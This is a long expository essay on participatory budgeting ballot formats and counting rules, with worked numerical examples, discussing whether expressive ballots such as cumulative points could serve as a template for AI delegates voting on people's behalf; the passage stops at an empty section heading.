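# Expressive Ballots from Participatory Budgeting as a Way to Elicit AI-Assisted Preferences

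## Participatory budgeting, AI delegates and the argument for borrowing the ballot

In participatory budgeting, residents propose, discuss and vote on projects to fund from a fixed public budget. A city usually runs the process, and the projects tend to be concrete, such as a playground or a job-training course. Many cities ask voters for more than a single choice. Some let residents approve several projects, while others give them points to put on one project or spread over many.

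Such ballots may also be useful for AI delegates, which are systems that state preferences, vote or deliberate for a particular person. Researchers have started to build them with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can interview a person and then speak for them. If a delegate can only answer "for" or "against", most of the information from the interview is lost. A points ballot could record how much the person cares about each option, which would help if the delegate represents this accurately and the count uses it.

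### From Porto Alegre to Boston

Porto Alegre, a southern Brazilian city of more than a million people, began the first participatory budget in 1989. The Workers' Party had won the mayor's office the year before on a promise to reverse decades of public spending in middle- and upper-class neighbourhoods, and it took over a bankrupt municipality. Wampler (2007), in the World Bank's *A Guide to Participatory Budgeting*, traces the process to two years of experiments in giving citizens a direct say while coping with the shortage of money. Fewer than 1,000 people took part in 1989 and 1990, but close to 8,000 did by 1992. The idea spread far beyond Brazil. The World Atlas of Participatory Budgeting, which the PB Network presents on its website, covers over 11,000 processes.

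Local rules differ, but Rey and Maly's survey of the mathematical literature, *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), describes the same steps in most places. Residents propose projects at meetings. Feasible proposals go onto a shortlist, each with a cost. Residents vote on the shortlist, and the city later reports on the winning projects' progress. Boston's 2026 cycle followed this pattern. According to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Winning Proposals of the 2026 Participatory Budgeting Initiative* (2026), residents submitted ideas for spending $2.2 million, community members refined them with city staff, and residents cast 4,841 votes to choose eight winners, including a legal defence fund for immigrants and a fresh food programme. Any resident aged 11 or over could vote, regardless of citizenship.

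Borrowing only the ballot omits the discussions and site visits that can precede a vote, which are easy to overlook because they produce no totals. The European Parliament's briefing *Participatory budgeting* (2024) lists reliance on public deliberation among the features that distinguish the method from other forms of participation. Rey and Maly note that some processes have no vote and choose projects through a series of meetings, as the first ones in Brazil typically did. In the Brazilian programmes Wampler describes, residents elected representatives to cast the final votes, and those representatives first toured the proposed sites by bus to judge the need for themselves.

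### What the voter writes and how the city counts it

The vote depends on two design choices, the ballot format and the counting rule. The ballot format is the form in which voters must answer, and the counting rule is the procedure that turns all their ballots into a set of funded projects. In Rey and Maly's notation, each project *p* has a cost *c(p)*, and the budget is *b*. Each voter *i* submits a ballot *A<sub>i</sub>*, and the rule selects a set of projects *π* whose total cost *c(π)* is at most *b*. Voters' preferences enter the rule only through the ballots, so a preference that a voter had no way to write down cannot affect the result.

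These are the common formats. Most of the examples come from *Input formats*, a guide for cities on a website that promotes a counting rule called the method of equal shares. The Boston cap comes from the City of Boston's *Ideas in Action* voting page.

| Ballot format | What the voter does | For instance |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice | Marks one project | Some cities, against the guide's strong advice |
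| Approval | Marks every project they support, often up to a cap | Up to 5 in Boston, up to 15 in Warsaw's districts |
| Ranking | Puts projects in order of preference | A top three in Kraków (2019–21) |
| Knapsack | Approves any number of projects that together fit the budget | Madrid, Barcelona |
| Score | Rates each project on a fixed scale | Four grades in Paris (2021–23) |
| Cumulative | Divides a fixed number of points among the projects | 5 points in Gdańsk (2016–22), 10 in Częstochowa |
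| Quadratic | Buys votes from a fixed stock of credits, at a price that rises with the square | Two votes for a project cost 4 credits, three cost 9 |

Every format except single choice is an expressive ballot, meaning that it records more than one choice. Approval ballots record a set of acceptable projects, rankings add order, and score, cumulative and quadratic ballots add strength of preference. The choice of ballot format is separate from the choice of counting rule. *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (2025), a simulation modelled on a vote in the Swiss town of Aarau, uses cumulative ballots and describes two rules for counting them.

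An invented example shows what information a ballot loses when each voter can mark only one project. One hundred residents of a neighbourhood vote on how to spend $100,000. There are three proposals: a new road surface for $100,000, a playground for $50,000, and wheelchair ramps for $50,000. The table shows which one project each group of residents would mark, and how each member of the group would divide ten points among the three.

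| Residents | Single choice | Points for road | Points for playground | Points for ramps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Road | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 30 | Playground | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 19 | Ramps | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| All 100, total points | | 204 | 412 | 384 |

On single-choice ballots, the road wins with 51 votes and uses up the money, so the other 49 residents get nothing. The result looks like a mandate for the road, but its supporters only slightly preferred it, while the residents who wanted ramps cared about little else. If the city instead counts points and funds the projects with the most points first, the playground and the ramps win, and together they cost exactly $100,000. Even the road's supporters had put six of their ten points on those two projects. The same preferences produce opposite outcomes under the two ballots, and nobody could tell this from the single-choice totals alone.

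### Three jobs for an AI system

Voting on a long list of projects takes time, and few people do it. In five Brazilian cities for which Wampler reports figures, between 1 and 4 percent of the population took part. AI could save voters time in at least three ways, which differ greatly in how much of the decision they leave to the voter.

The most modest use of AI is to explain the options. Rochester Hills, Michigan, used a chatbot to answer residents' questions about its 300-page budget, according to a vendor's case study reported by Smart Cities Dive. A proposal in New York City's participatory budgeting process would fund a chatbot that summarizes ballot initiatives in plain language. An explanation can be slanted, but the person still fills in the ballot.

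A system could also draft a ballot for the person to read, change and approve, which requires guessing preferences the person has not stated. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested such guesses with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between pairs of proposals drawn from 67 policies of the two main candidates. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the rest more accurately than a rule that assumes voters always choose proposals from the candidate on their own side, left or right. The models therefore picked up some variety within each camp, which expressive ballots are meant to record.

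The third job is to vote in the person's absence. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform that comes close to this. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of their views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those for which the memory seems sufficient. It then writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the candidate statements for the group's position. The user can correct all of this later, but need not know about most of it when it happens.

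The same prediction can serve as a draft that the person sees before it counts, or as an absentee vote cast without their seeing it. The difference is smaller in practice, because someone who approves forty drafts without reading them is in effect absent.

In both of these jobs it matters whose preferences end up on the ballot. Low and colleagues stipulate that agents on their platform hold no perspectives of their own and represent only the user's. This is a design goal, and whether a given model meets it has to be measured. The measurement requires knowing the model default, the answer that the model tends to give whoever it represents. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), a study of AI votes on policy proposals, obtains the default with a separate prompt. For a represented vote, the model receives a written profile of a voter and predicts how that voter would decide. For the default, the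 prompt leaves out the voter and asks for the model's own opinion on whether the policy would benefit society. If the two answers match for every profile, the profiles are not changing the model's predictions. A default is a regularity in output, and it can affect the ballot whether or not the model wants anything.

### The argument in four premises

A budgeting ballot forces an AI delegate to make trade-offs that it can gloss over when it argues a person's case in words. Some of the best evidence comes from *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), in which AI delegates for simulated people first wrote policy statements together. Over 1,000 deliberations, the agents agreed so readily that each discussion closed at the earliest possible round. When the agents then had to divide a budget of 100 percent among four priorities, outcomes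 began to vary.

Discussion had another drawback in their experiments. Across 5,947 simulated budget deliberations, a person's wishes had more influence on the group's budget if the person told their agent to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Ballots have the advantage of giving a wordy delegate no more points than a terse one, but they leave out the reasons that a discussion can bring out.

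The case for using the expressive ballot as a template then rests on four premises:

1. Expressive ballots record more of what voters want than a single choice does.
2. A suitable counting rule carries that information into the outcome.
3. Human voters supply preferences that are stable, independent and authorised enough for this to work.
4. AI delegates supply such preferences too.

"Stable" means the person would give much the same answer next week, or to the same question in another form. "Independent" means the ballot comes from the voter's own view rather than from a source shared with many other ballots. "Authorised" means the person has agreed to let this ballot count as theirs.

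A more detailed ballot does not guarantee more information. Skowron, Szufa and colleagues (2020) favour dividing points among projects in *Participatory Budgeting with Cumulative Votes*, but they call the effort it takes perhaps the main objection to the format. A tired voter may assign points almost at random. In an experiment with 1,800 online participants that Rey and Maly summarise, approving up to five projects came out ahead of the richer formats on speed, ease and even how expressive people found it, though not by a large margin. Feeling that a ballot expresses one's views is weak evidence that it does, since an approval ballot cannot show that a voter wanted one project five times as much as another. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that voters will use whatever precision a ballot offers.

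Information on the ballots can also be lost in the count. Skowron and colleagues imagine 20 projects of equal cost, a budget for ten of them, and 100 voters. Sixty voters divide their points evenly over the first ten projects, and forty do the same over the other ten. Greedy rules, which fund projects in order of support while money lasts, choose the first ten. The forty get nothing, although their ballots stated their wishes clearly. Proportional rules, under which a group controls a share of the budget close to its share of the voters, are meant to prevent this, so the premise may hold with the right rule. *Input formats* also reports that, in experiments and simulations, the choice of ballot format has had only a small effect on which projects win. If that holds generally, much of the detail added by more expressive ballots doesn't affect the outcome.

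Rey and Maly warn against treating a ballot as a copy of the voter's preferences, because almost no counting rule in the field prevents strategic voting, and because even honest voters may be unable to put their preferences into the required form. In the neighbourhood example, if the 51 road supporters strategically put all ten points on the road, it gets 510 points against 259 for the playground and 231 for the ramps, and the points ballot gives the same result as the single-choice ballot. People may also form a preference while they answer, in which case a different ballot format would have led them to a different preference. Voters are not fully independent either. Wampler notes that participants rely on the government for financial information and that passionate appeals may sway them on site visits. Authorisation is easier to establish, since people authorise a ballot by filling it in.

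For AI delegates, authorisation is no longer automatic, and independence is also in doubt. On the Habermolt platform, Low and colleagues measured the textual similarity of opinions within the same discussion, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting the user scored 0.745 on average, while those that followed an interview on the topic scored 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unsupervised opinions opened with the same phrase. They interpreted this as a sign that agents were expressing the model's leanings on a topic instead of the user's. The interview group contained only 33 opinions, and variety is an imperfect measure of fidelity, the agreement between an AI-written ballot and the one the person would have cast. But a large electorate does not average out errors that come from a default many delegates share.

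If people's own preferences are unstable and shift with the question, a delegate has no fixed preferences to match, and its low fidelity may be partly due to the person's inconsistency. A good counting rule may tolerate some of this. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) argue in *Generative AI voting* that fair collective choice is resilient to the biases and inconsistencies of language models. If they are right, a delegate's ballot could contain some errors and still serve its purpose, and the amount of error it could contain would depend on the counting rule.

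## What a cumulative ballot records and what it leaves out

In the formal definition Skowron and colleagues use, voter *j* casts a cumulative ballot by giving each project *p* a value *v<sub>j</sub>(p)* ≥ 0, with the values summing to 1. Cities usually hand out whole points, so the values on a ten-point ballot are multiples of 0.1. In the neighbourhood example, a resident who put eight points on the playground and two on the ramps gave the playground a value of 0.8, the ramps 0.2 and the road 0.

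Because no value can be negative, a zero can mean that the voter doesn't care about a project or that they oppose it. Rey and Maly find the same ambiguity in a missing tick on an approval ballot. The residents who gave the road nothing may be indifferent to it or may dread the extra traffic.

### What points add to ticks and rankings

With 24 projects on the list, a voter can fill in a single-choice ballot in 24 ways. Approving exactly five projects allows 42,504 different ballots, and dividing ten points allows about 93 million. These figures are only a ceiling, since voters may use few of the possibilities. One person's answers give a better idea of what the extra room is for. Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, had students in Zurich vote on the same 24 fictional projects in six formats, and they print one participant's votes. Three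 of the formats look like this:

| Project | Select five | Rank five | Divide ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike lanes | ✓ | 1st | 4 |
| Multicultural festival | ✓ | 2nd | 3 |
| More night buses | ✓ | 3rd | 1 |
| Free bathing area | ✓ | 4th | 1 |
| More trees | ✓ | 5th | 1 |

The ticks make the five projects look equally good. The ranking shows which ones the participant preferred, but the experimenters counted it as five points for first place, four for second and so on, which spaces the projects evenly. The points ballot suggests that the real gap was between the top two and the rest. The night buses got a fifth of this person's support from the ranking but only a tenth from the points ballot.

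A city needs a conversion of this kind before it can add rankings together. *Input formats* lists several scales in use and says that there is no objective way to choose one. Gdynia in Poland used 5-4-3-2-1, and New South Wales used 10-5-3-2-1, so the first choice in an identical ranking was worth 33 percent of a ballot in Gdynia and 48 percent in New South Wales. On a cumulative ballot, voters divide the points among the projects themselves, so the city doesn't have to choose a scale.

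Points record fewer of the projects a participant would accept. Participants ticked 10.6 projects on average when they could tick any number, but spread ten points over only 5.2. The participant in the table ticked eight projects but gave no points to three of them. Unlimited ticks are more useful to a city that wants to know everything a resident would find acceptable, while points give it more information about what they would put first.

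### Why the fixed total matters

A score ballot limits the score for each project but not the total. A voter can give the road, the playground and the ramps five out of five each, which doesn't help in choosing between them. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) describes votes under score voting as "free", because an extreme score for one project doesn't limit the scores a voter can give the others. On a cumulative ballot, the voter has to take another point for the ramps from the playground or the road.

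Because the total is fixed, a cumulative ballot doesn't record whether a resident likes all the projects or none of them much. A resident who scores the three projects 5, 5 and 5 and one who scores them 1, 1 and 1 would both have to put a third of their support on each.

Voters also trade off points rather than money, so a point for the $100,000 road uses up as much of the ballot as a point for the $50,000 playground. Knapsack ballots, on which the chosen projects must fit the budget, do make voters face costs. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026) reports that in real votes on the Stanford Participatory Budgeting platform, an online system that cities use, voters often chose cheaper projects on knapsack ballots than on ballots that only capped the number of approvals. A points ballot doesn't push voters toward cheaper projects in this way. The Zurich participants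 rated the importance of cost to their choices at 2.04 out of 5, compared with 4.13 for the type of project.

### The same voter under quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, casting *n* votes for a project takes *n*² credits, so each additional vote takes more credits than the last. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) gives the equivalent rule that the number of votes is the square root of the credits spent. Suppose the playground supporter has 100 tokens to divide between the playground and the ramps. The table shows how much support each project would receive under different divisions, with the tokens treated first as cumulative points and then as quadratic credits.

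| Tokens for playground and ramps | As cumulative points | As quadratic votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
| 80 and 20 | 80 and 20 | 8.9 and 4.5 |
| 64 and 36 | 64 and 36 | 8 and 6 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 7.1 and 7.1 |

The supporter's four-to-one division becomes two-to-one in votes. To give the playground four times as many votes as the ramps, they would have to spend about 94 credits on it and 6 on the ramps. With few credits and only whole votes, that ratio may be impossible. Four votes and one vote require 16 + 1 = 17 credits, so a voter with ten credits can get no closer than three to one.

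If credits are finely divisible, the two ballots hold the same information, because anyone can convert one into the other by squaring or taking square roots. They differ in the incentives they give voters. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, analysed a vote between two alternatives in which people buy votes with money. If a voter gains *u* when her side wins, and one more vote has probability *q* of deciding the result, that vote is worth *qu* to her. After she has bought *v* votes, the next costs roughly 2*v*, so she stops when 2*v* = *qu*, or *v* = *qu*/2. If everyone faces the same *q*, a voter with twice as much at stake buys twice as many votes. With a flat price per vote, she would have no such stopping point and would buy either none or all she could afford.

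Lalley and Weyl also show that when all voters act this way, *q* varies between voters, although it is nearly the same for those whose stakes are not extreme. Collusion is another weakness. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) warns that voters who secretly trade votes can get around the rule that each extra vote takes more credits. A single voter needs 100 credits to cast ten votes for one project, but ten people who agree to cast one vote each use only ten credits between them.

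In participatory budgeting, a city would more likely give everyone the same number of credits, which are worthless after the vote. The argument then applies only within each ballot. Voters have a reason to buy votes in proportion to how much they value each project, but those with more at stake get no extra credits.

### How much is at stake for each voter

Cumulative ballots have the same problem. Suppose Ana uses a wheelchair and cannot reach the shops without the ramps, while Ben would find them handy for his suitcase. Neither cares much about the playground or wants the road. If we could measure their benefits on one scale, Ana might gain 90 from the ramps and 10 from the playground, while Ben might gain 9 and 1. Both would still give the ramps nine of their ten points.

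When a city adds up Ana's and Ben's points, it gives them equal influence. That is fair in the way that one person, one vote is reasonably fair, but the total does not measure how much good the ramps would do. In Rey and Maly's version of the ballot, the values may sum to less than 1, so Ben could leave some points unspent to show that he doesn't mind much, but he would only be giving up influence. Selling votes would reveal some differences in how much the result matters to each person, but if Ben were much richer, he could outbid Ana even if it mattered less to him.

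Researchers often assume that voters' benefits are comparable so they can measure how much a ballot format loses. The usual measure, distortion, compares the highest total benefit a city could achieve if it knew everyone's full preferences with what it can achieve from the ballots alone. Rey and Maly report worst-case results for four formats, though not for cumulative ballots. With *m* projects and a counting rule with no randomness, rankings by value can lose a factor on the order of *m*², while the loss for knapsack ballots grows exponentially with *m*. Knapsack ballots do worse even though they take account of the budget, so a more sophisticated format is not necessarily more informative for this purpose.

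### Projects that depend on each other

A points ballot has one entry per project and none for combinations of projects. Suppose a city proposes to build a cycle path in two halves. A commuter needs both halves to get to the station. A parent wants somewhere safe for a child to practise, and either half would do. Both voters put five points on each half, so their ballots don't show this difference.

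| What the city builds | Points on funded projects | Benefit to the commuter | Benefit to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One half | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Both halves | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The two ballots are identical, and if the city builds only one half, the points misrepresent both people's preferences. Many counting rules nevertheless assume additivity, meaning that a set of projects is worth the sum of what the voter thinks each project is worth. *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, 2023) also makes this assumption, but gives a counterexample in which a voter much prefers one new library to either none or two, and does not care which of two sites the city picks.

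A ballot can't realistically cover every combination of projects. According to Rey and Maly, Warsaw's city vote had 138 projects in 2023, which form more than 10<sup>41</sup> sets, even if many would exceed the budget. On a knapsack ballot, voters choose only their favourite set. Flanigan and Volić point out that this doesn't show how voters rank the other sets or which projects they see as substitutes or complements.

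A city could instead ask about a few likely connections between projects. *A Mechanism for Participatory Budgeting With Funding Constraints and Project Interactions* (2023) sorts projects into themes, such as public safety or food support, and assumes that only projects within the same theme affect each other's value. Each voter can treat two projects in a theme as complements, substitutes or independent, so the commuter and the parent could submit different ballots, but the form would be more complicated. The ballot would also miss any connection between the path and a project in another theme.

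### Weights on projects without reasons

People sometimes call points ballots multi-dimensional, and they do have more dimensions than a vote for or against. With three projects, the voter can choose two numbers freely, and the fixed total determines the third. But the dimensions are the projects, not the values that led the voter to support them.

One resident may give seven points to tree planting because her flat overheats in summer, and another because he wants more birds. Their ballots look the same, but if the city finds that the trees won't fit and offers canvas awnings instead, the first resident would probably give her seven points to the awnings and the second would move his to another project. An AI delegate that had interviewed them might know this, but it couldn't record it on the ballot.

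Asking directly about values would help only partly. Before the vote, Yang and colleagues had participants divide 100 points among transport, culture and nature to show how much they cared about each. Each category contained a third of the projects. When participants later divided ten points among projects, they gave about half of them, on average, to their top category. That is well above a third, so the category helped to explain the vote, but it alone would not have predicted where the other half went. Location also mattered, since half of the points went to projects in the district that the participant felt closest to, which contained a quarter of the projects.

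### Shares of money or degrees of benefit

A voter who gives eight of ten points to the playground and two to the ramps can mean at least three things. They may want to spend 80 percent of their own share of the budget on the playground, which would be $800 if 100 voters split $100,000 equally. They may think the city should spend 80 percent of the whole budget on playgrounds. Or they may expect the playground to bring four times as much benefit as the ramps.

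Skowron and colleagues choose the first reading and mention the second as an alternative. Rey and Maly object that the second does not suit projects that a city must fund fully or not at all. In the example, 80 percent of the budget is $80,000, but the playground costs $50,000, so the city can't spend that much on it. The benefit reading differs from both of the others when a project is cheap. Someone might think that a $2,000 bench would do the most good of any project on the list, without wanting to spend more than $2,000 on it.

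Even when everyone knows that the numbers are shares of the whole budget, a ballot doesn't settle which compromise the voter would accept. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, give the example of a voter whose ideal split among three issues is 50, 30 and 20. Which of three other budgets would this voter like best? The answer depends on how they judge a departure from the ideal:

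| Budget on offer | Sum of the differences (lower is better) | Sum of the squared differences (lower is better) | Smallest share of an ideal amount (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41, 30, 29 | **18** | 162 | 0.82 |
| 43, 40, 17 | 20 | **158** | 0.85 |
| 43, 26, 31 | 22 | 186 | **0.86** |

Each way of judging leads to a different budget. Theorists have used all three, and their choice affects what they can prove about a counting rule.

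To find out which theory people follow, Amster and colleagues asked a sample of Israeli voters for their ideal budgets and then had them choose between pairs of other budgets, built so that the theories predicted different choices. The 82 polls yielded 1,778 usable sets of answers. None of the five theories tested explained most people's choices. For each theory, there was at least one comparison in which under a quarter of participants followed it at least 90 percent of the time. Many people minded a cut more or less than an increase of the same size, and cared more about some issues than others. But almost 90 percent gave answers consistent with the weaker idea that a budget gets better as it moves towards their ideal. A person's ideal budget is therefore reliable evidence about how they view other outcomes, but it isn't enough to predict most choices between compromises.

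### What voters make of the formats

A ballot may confuse voters even if it lets them express how strong their preferences are. Three studies of voters' opinions differ on which format is the most expressive.

Yang and colleagues ran their study in March 2023 with 180 students from Zurich's two main universities, 164 of whom had never heard of participatory budgeting. The students voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs and could earn up to 20 extra francs if the winning projects matched their votes. Everyone used six voting formats in the same order: ticking any number of projects, ticking five, dividing five points, dividing ten points, ranking five projects, and dividing ten points among the five they had just ranked. Afterwards, they rated how well each format captured their preferences and ranked all six in the order they would recommend them to a city.

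Participants found the last three formats the most expressive. When they ranked the formats by which they would recommend, ranking five projects and dividing ten points among five chosen projects practically tied for first, with average positions of 2.31 and 2.36. Dividing ten points freely came next at 3.11, followed by ticking five projects at 3.93, dividing five points at 4.38 and unlimited ticks at 4.93. A format's expressiveness strongly predicted whether people recommended it, while its ease of use made almost no difference. Participants found dividing five points the hardest format to use and no more expressive than ticking five projects, and many complained that it gave them too few points. The city of Aarau later chose a ten-point ballot, drawing on the experiment's early results.

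Fairstein and colleagues found nearly the opposite result in their online experiment, where approving up to five projects was rated highest for capturing preferences. They recruited about 1,800 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person voted once, in one of four invented elections with 10 or 20 projects, using one of six formats: approving up to five projects, a knapsack ballot, dividing 100 points, ranking every project, ranking every project by value for money, or approving every project worth at least a certain number of points. The approval ballot's lead was statistically significant over the points ballot and two of the others, but not over the knapsack ballot or the plain ranking.

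The participants also took a memory test about the vote they had just cast, and those who had divided points did worst. The test may have been a little unfair to them. Approval voters had to pick the one project they had approved from a list with three they had not, while points voters had to pick which of four projects they had given the most points, and they might have given points to some of the others too. But people who ranked projects faced a similar question about their top choice and did best, so the wording can't be the whole explanation, and dividing 100 points was probably harder to do with care.

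Wellings, Banaie Heravan and colleagues (2023), in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, added cumulative and quadratic ballots to the Stanford platform, with bars that showed voters how many points they had left. They tested only the cumulative ballot, comparing it with a ranking among 27 students at the University of Fribourg, out of 90 invited. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students gave the cumulative ballot an average of 7.63 for letting people express their preferences, and the ranking 6.06. Three quarters preferred the cumulative ballot. But when asked about voting methods in general, they leaned towards simple and less accurate ones.

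This evidence is weak. Wellings and colleagues call the difference in ratings significant, but their p-value is 0.15, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The averages and percentages also fit 16 answers better than 27 (12, 3 and 1 out of 16 give the reported 75, 19 and 6 percent), so some respondents probably skipped these questions. Wellings and colleagues expect the findings to carry over to quadratic voting, but nobody in the study cast a quadratic ballot, and people might be confused by a system in which each extra vote takes more credits than the last.

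Much of the disagreement between the two larger experiments comes from how many ballot formats participants had tried. The Zurich students had used all six, so they could notice what ticking five projects left out. Each Mechanical Turk participant had seen only one, and someone who has just ticked five projects without trouble has little reason to notice that the ballot can't show which one they wanted most. Fairstein and colleagues suggest this explanation, and add that people may have confused expressiveness with ease of use.

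The formats differed as well. The points ballot that did badly on Mechanical Turk had 100 points, and the ones that did well in Zurich had ten. The two best-liked formats in Zurich also had voters narrow the list of 24 projects to five. Neither experiment tested the other's version of a points ballot, so the results don't directly contradict each other about any single version.

The Zurich result may partly reflect the order in which the students used the formats. The three they found most expressive were the last three they used, when they already knew the projects well. Yang and colleagues reply that participants did not find the later formats easier, but the order could still have affected how expressive the formats seemed. Repeating the study with the order shuffled would test this, preferably with participants who aren't all students.

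### Whether expressive ballots record more

Premise 1, that expressive ballots record more of what voters want than a single choice does, holds. A points ballot shows a voter's favourite project unless there is a tie, and it also shows how the voter divided the points, which a single choice doesn't record. People also use this extra detail. With ten points, the Zurich students typically supported about five projects and gave some of them more points than others. When they divided ten points among five projects they had already picked, a quarter of them gave at least one of the five no points, a difference that wouldn't have been recorded if they had only ticked the five projects.

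Some of this detail is noise. Only 66 percent of the students gave points that never contradicted the ranking they had made minutes earlier on the previous screen. The rest reversed at least one pair of projects.

The advantage over an approval ballot capped at five projects is smaller and depends on the design. Ten points seem worth the effort, but five points are not clearly better than five ticks, and no experiment has shown that voters can use 100 points well. These studies cover quadratic ballots only in theory, with no evidence from voters.

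A good points ballot adds the relative weight one person gives to separate projects. An AI delegate might learn from an interview that its user can't leave home without the ramps, or wants the cycle path only if the city builds all of it, but it can't record either fact on a cumulative ballot.

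## How the counting rule keeps or loses minority preferences

Recording how strongly residents feel is of little use if the counting rule doesn't use that information. Most cities use a greedy rule, under which a majority can direct the whole budget to its preferred projects even when every voter fills in a points ballot honestly.

### Sixty voters against forty

In an example from Skowron and colleagues, 60 voters want one set of ten projects and 40 want another. In dollars, suppose each project costs $10,000 and the budget is $100,000, so each voter's share is $1,000. Each voter divides their points evenly among their ten favourites, which puts $100 on each. Each project the majority wants then has $6,000 behind it, and each project the minority wants has $4,000, so a greedy rule funds only the majority's projects.

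Skowron and colleagues consider sorting the projects by total points, by points relative to cost, or by the gap between a project's cost and the money voters put toward it. Since every project here costs the same, all three give the same order. Even a majority of 51 voters to 49 would take everything.

The forty lose partly because they spread their points too widely. If they agreed to put all their points on six of their ten projects, each of the six would have $6,667 behind it and rank above the sixty's projects. The forty would then get six projects and the sixty only four. So the result of a greedy count depends on both the size of each group and how well it coordinates.

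Another approach is to look for a set of projects that leaves nobody too badly off. One such rule, smoothed Nash welfare, gives each voter a score made of two parts: the share of their points that went to funded projects, plus the largest share that any affordable set could have given them. It then picks the set for which the product of all the scores is highest. In the example, the second part is 1 for everyone, since the city could afford all ten of any voter's favourites. If a fraction *y* of the ten funded projects goes to the sixty, the product is

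(1 + *y*)<sup>60</sup> × (2 − *y*)<sup>40</sup>.

The product is largest at *y* = 0.8, so the sixty voters get eight projects and the forty get two, half their proportional share. The added 1 causes this skew. Without it, the product would peak at *y* = 0.6, but any set of projects that left a single voter with nothing would score zero, however good it was for everyone else.

### Moving support to where it can be used

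Skowron and colleagues instead adapt the single transferable vote, a method that some countries use to elect parliaments. If a candidate has more votes than they need, or too few to win, some or all of those votes move to the voters' other choices. In the cumulative version, the votes are money. With budget *L* and *n* voters, project *p* is eligible for funding if

*L* · Σ<sub>j</sub> *v<sub>j</sub>(p)* / *n* ≥ *c(p)*,

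which means that the shares of the budget that voters have put on the project cover its cost.

In the neighbourhood with 100 residents and $100,000, each of a resident's ten points is worth $100. The $100,000 road has $20,400 behind it, the $50,000 playground has $41,200, and the $50,000 ramps have $38,400. The count then goes as follows:

1. No project is eligible, so the rule eliminates the one furthest short of its cost, which is the road. Each of its 51 supporters had $400 on it. They had given the other two projects three points each, so $200 of this moves to the playground and $200 to the ramps.
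2. The playground now has $51,400. The rule funds it and moves the surplus of $1,400 to the other project its supporters wanted, the ramps. Each supporter gets back the same proportion of what they had put on the playground, about 2.7 percent.
3. The surplus brings the ramps from $48,600 to exactly $50,000, so the rule funds them too.

If money remains once every project has been funded or eliminated, the rule goes back through the eliminated projects, starting with the last one eliminated, and funds any that fit within the remaining budget.

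The same procedure gives the sixty and the forty their proportional shares:

| Point in the count | Sixty's projects still in | Money on each | Forty's projects still in | Money on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | $6,000 | 10 | $4,000 |
| After 4 eliminations | 10 | $6,000 | 6 | $6,667 |
| After 9 eliminations | 7 | $8,571 | 4 | $10,000 |
| After 10 eliminations | 6 | $10,000 | 4, already funded | |

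Whenever the rule drops one of the forty's projects, the money moves to other projects they support, so they end up with four projects without having to coordinate.

Transfers can also have the perverse effect of making a project lose because voters gave it more. Suppose 12 voters have $12,000 to spend on one of three projects, A, B and C, which cost $10,000 each. Eight of them put just under half of their share on A, a quarter on B and just over a quarter on C. Two others put everything on B, and the last two put everything on C. A has slightly less than the others, so the rule eliminates it first, and C goes on to win. But if the eight had each moved a few dollars from B to C, B would have been eliminated first. About two thirds of what they had on B would then have moved to A, and A would have won instead of C. Skowron and colleagues prove that extra support can hurt a winning project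 under all six rules they compare, including the greedy ones.

### The method of equal shares with points

Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron introduced the method of equal shares in 2021. According to Flanigan and Volić, cities in the Netherlands, Poland and Switzerland used it between 2023 and 2025. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, a guide on the website that promotes the method, covers both points ballots and approval ballots. It treats an approval ballot as a points ballot in which every score is 0 or 1.

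This method also gives each voter an equal share of the budget, but the points don't fix in advance where the money goes. They set how much a voter pays for a project compared with its other supporters. In the version that Rey and Maly give for ballots with scores, voter *i* contributes

min(money *i* has left, *α* · *A<sub>i</sub>(p)*)

to project *p*, where *A<sub>i</sub>(p)* is the number of points and *α* is a price per point. For each project, the count finds the lowest price at which the contributions cover the cost. It funds the project with the lowest price, charges the supporters, and repeats this until no project's supporters can afford it.

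In the neighbourhood, only 51 residents gave the road points, and their combined $51,000 can't cover its cost. The playground costs $50,000 and received 412 points, or about $121 per point. The ramps would cost $146 per point, partly because the 19 residents who gave them nine points can't pay more than $1,000 each, so the playground is funded first.

| Each resident in the group | Pays for the playground | Has left | Pays for the ramps |
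|---|---|---|---|
| 51 who favoured the road | $364 (3 points) | $636 | $636 |
| 30 who favoured the playground | $971 (8 points) | $29 | $29 |
| 19 who favoured the ramps | $121 (1 point) | $879 | $879 |
| All 100 together | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Together, the voters have just enough money left to pay for the ramps. The 30 playground supporters have almost nothing left by then, so they have little say over the second project. A majority can't win every round for the same reason. In the example with 60 and 40 voters, each of the 60 pays $167 per project and can afford six, while each of the 40 pays $250 and can afford four.

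The method often leaves money unspent. In real elections it allocates only 45 percent of the budget on average, according to *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024). Cities therefore add a step to spend more of the budget. One option is to raise every voter's share by one unit of currency and rerun the whole count, repeating this until the winners would cost more than the real budget. The city then uses the last result it could afford. It could instead spend the remainder with a greedy rule, but if more than half of the budget is left, the greedy rule would decide most of the spending.

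### What a minority can count on

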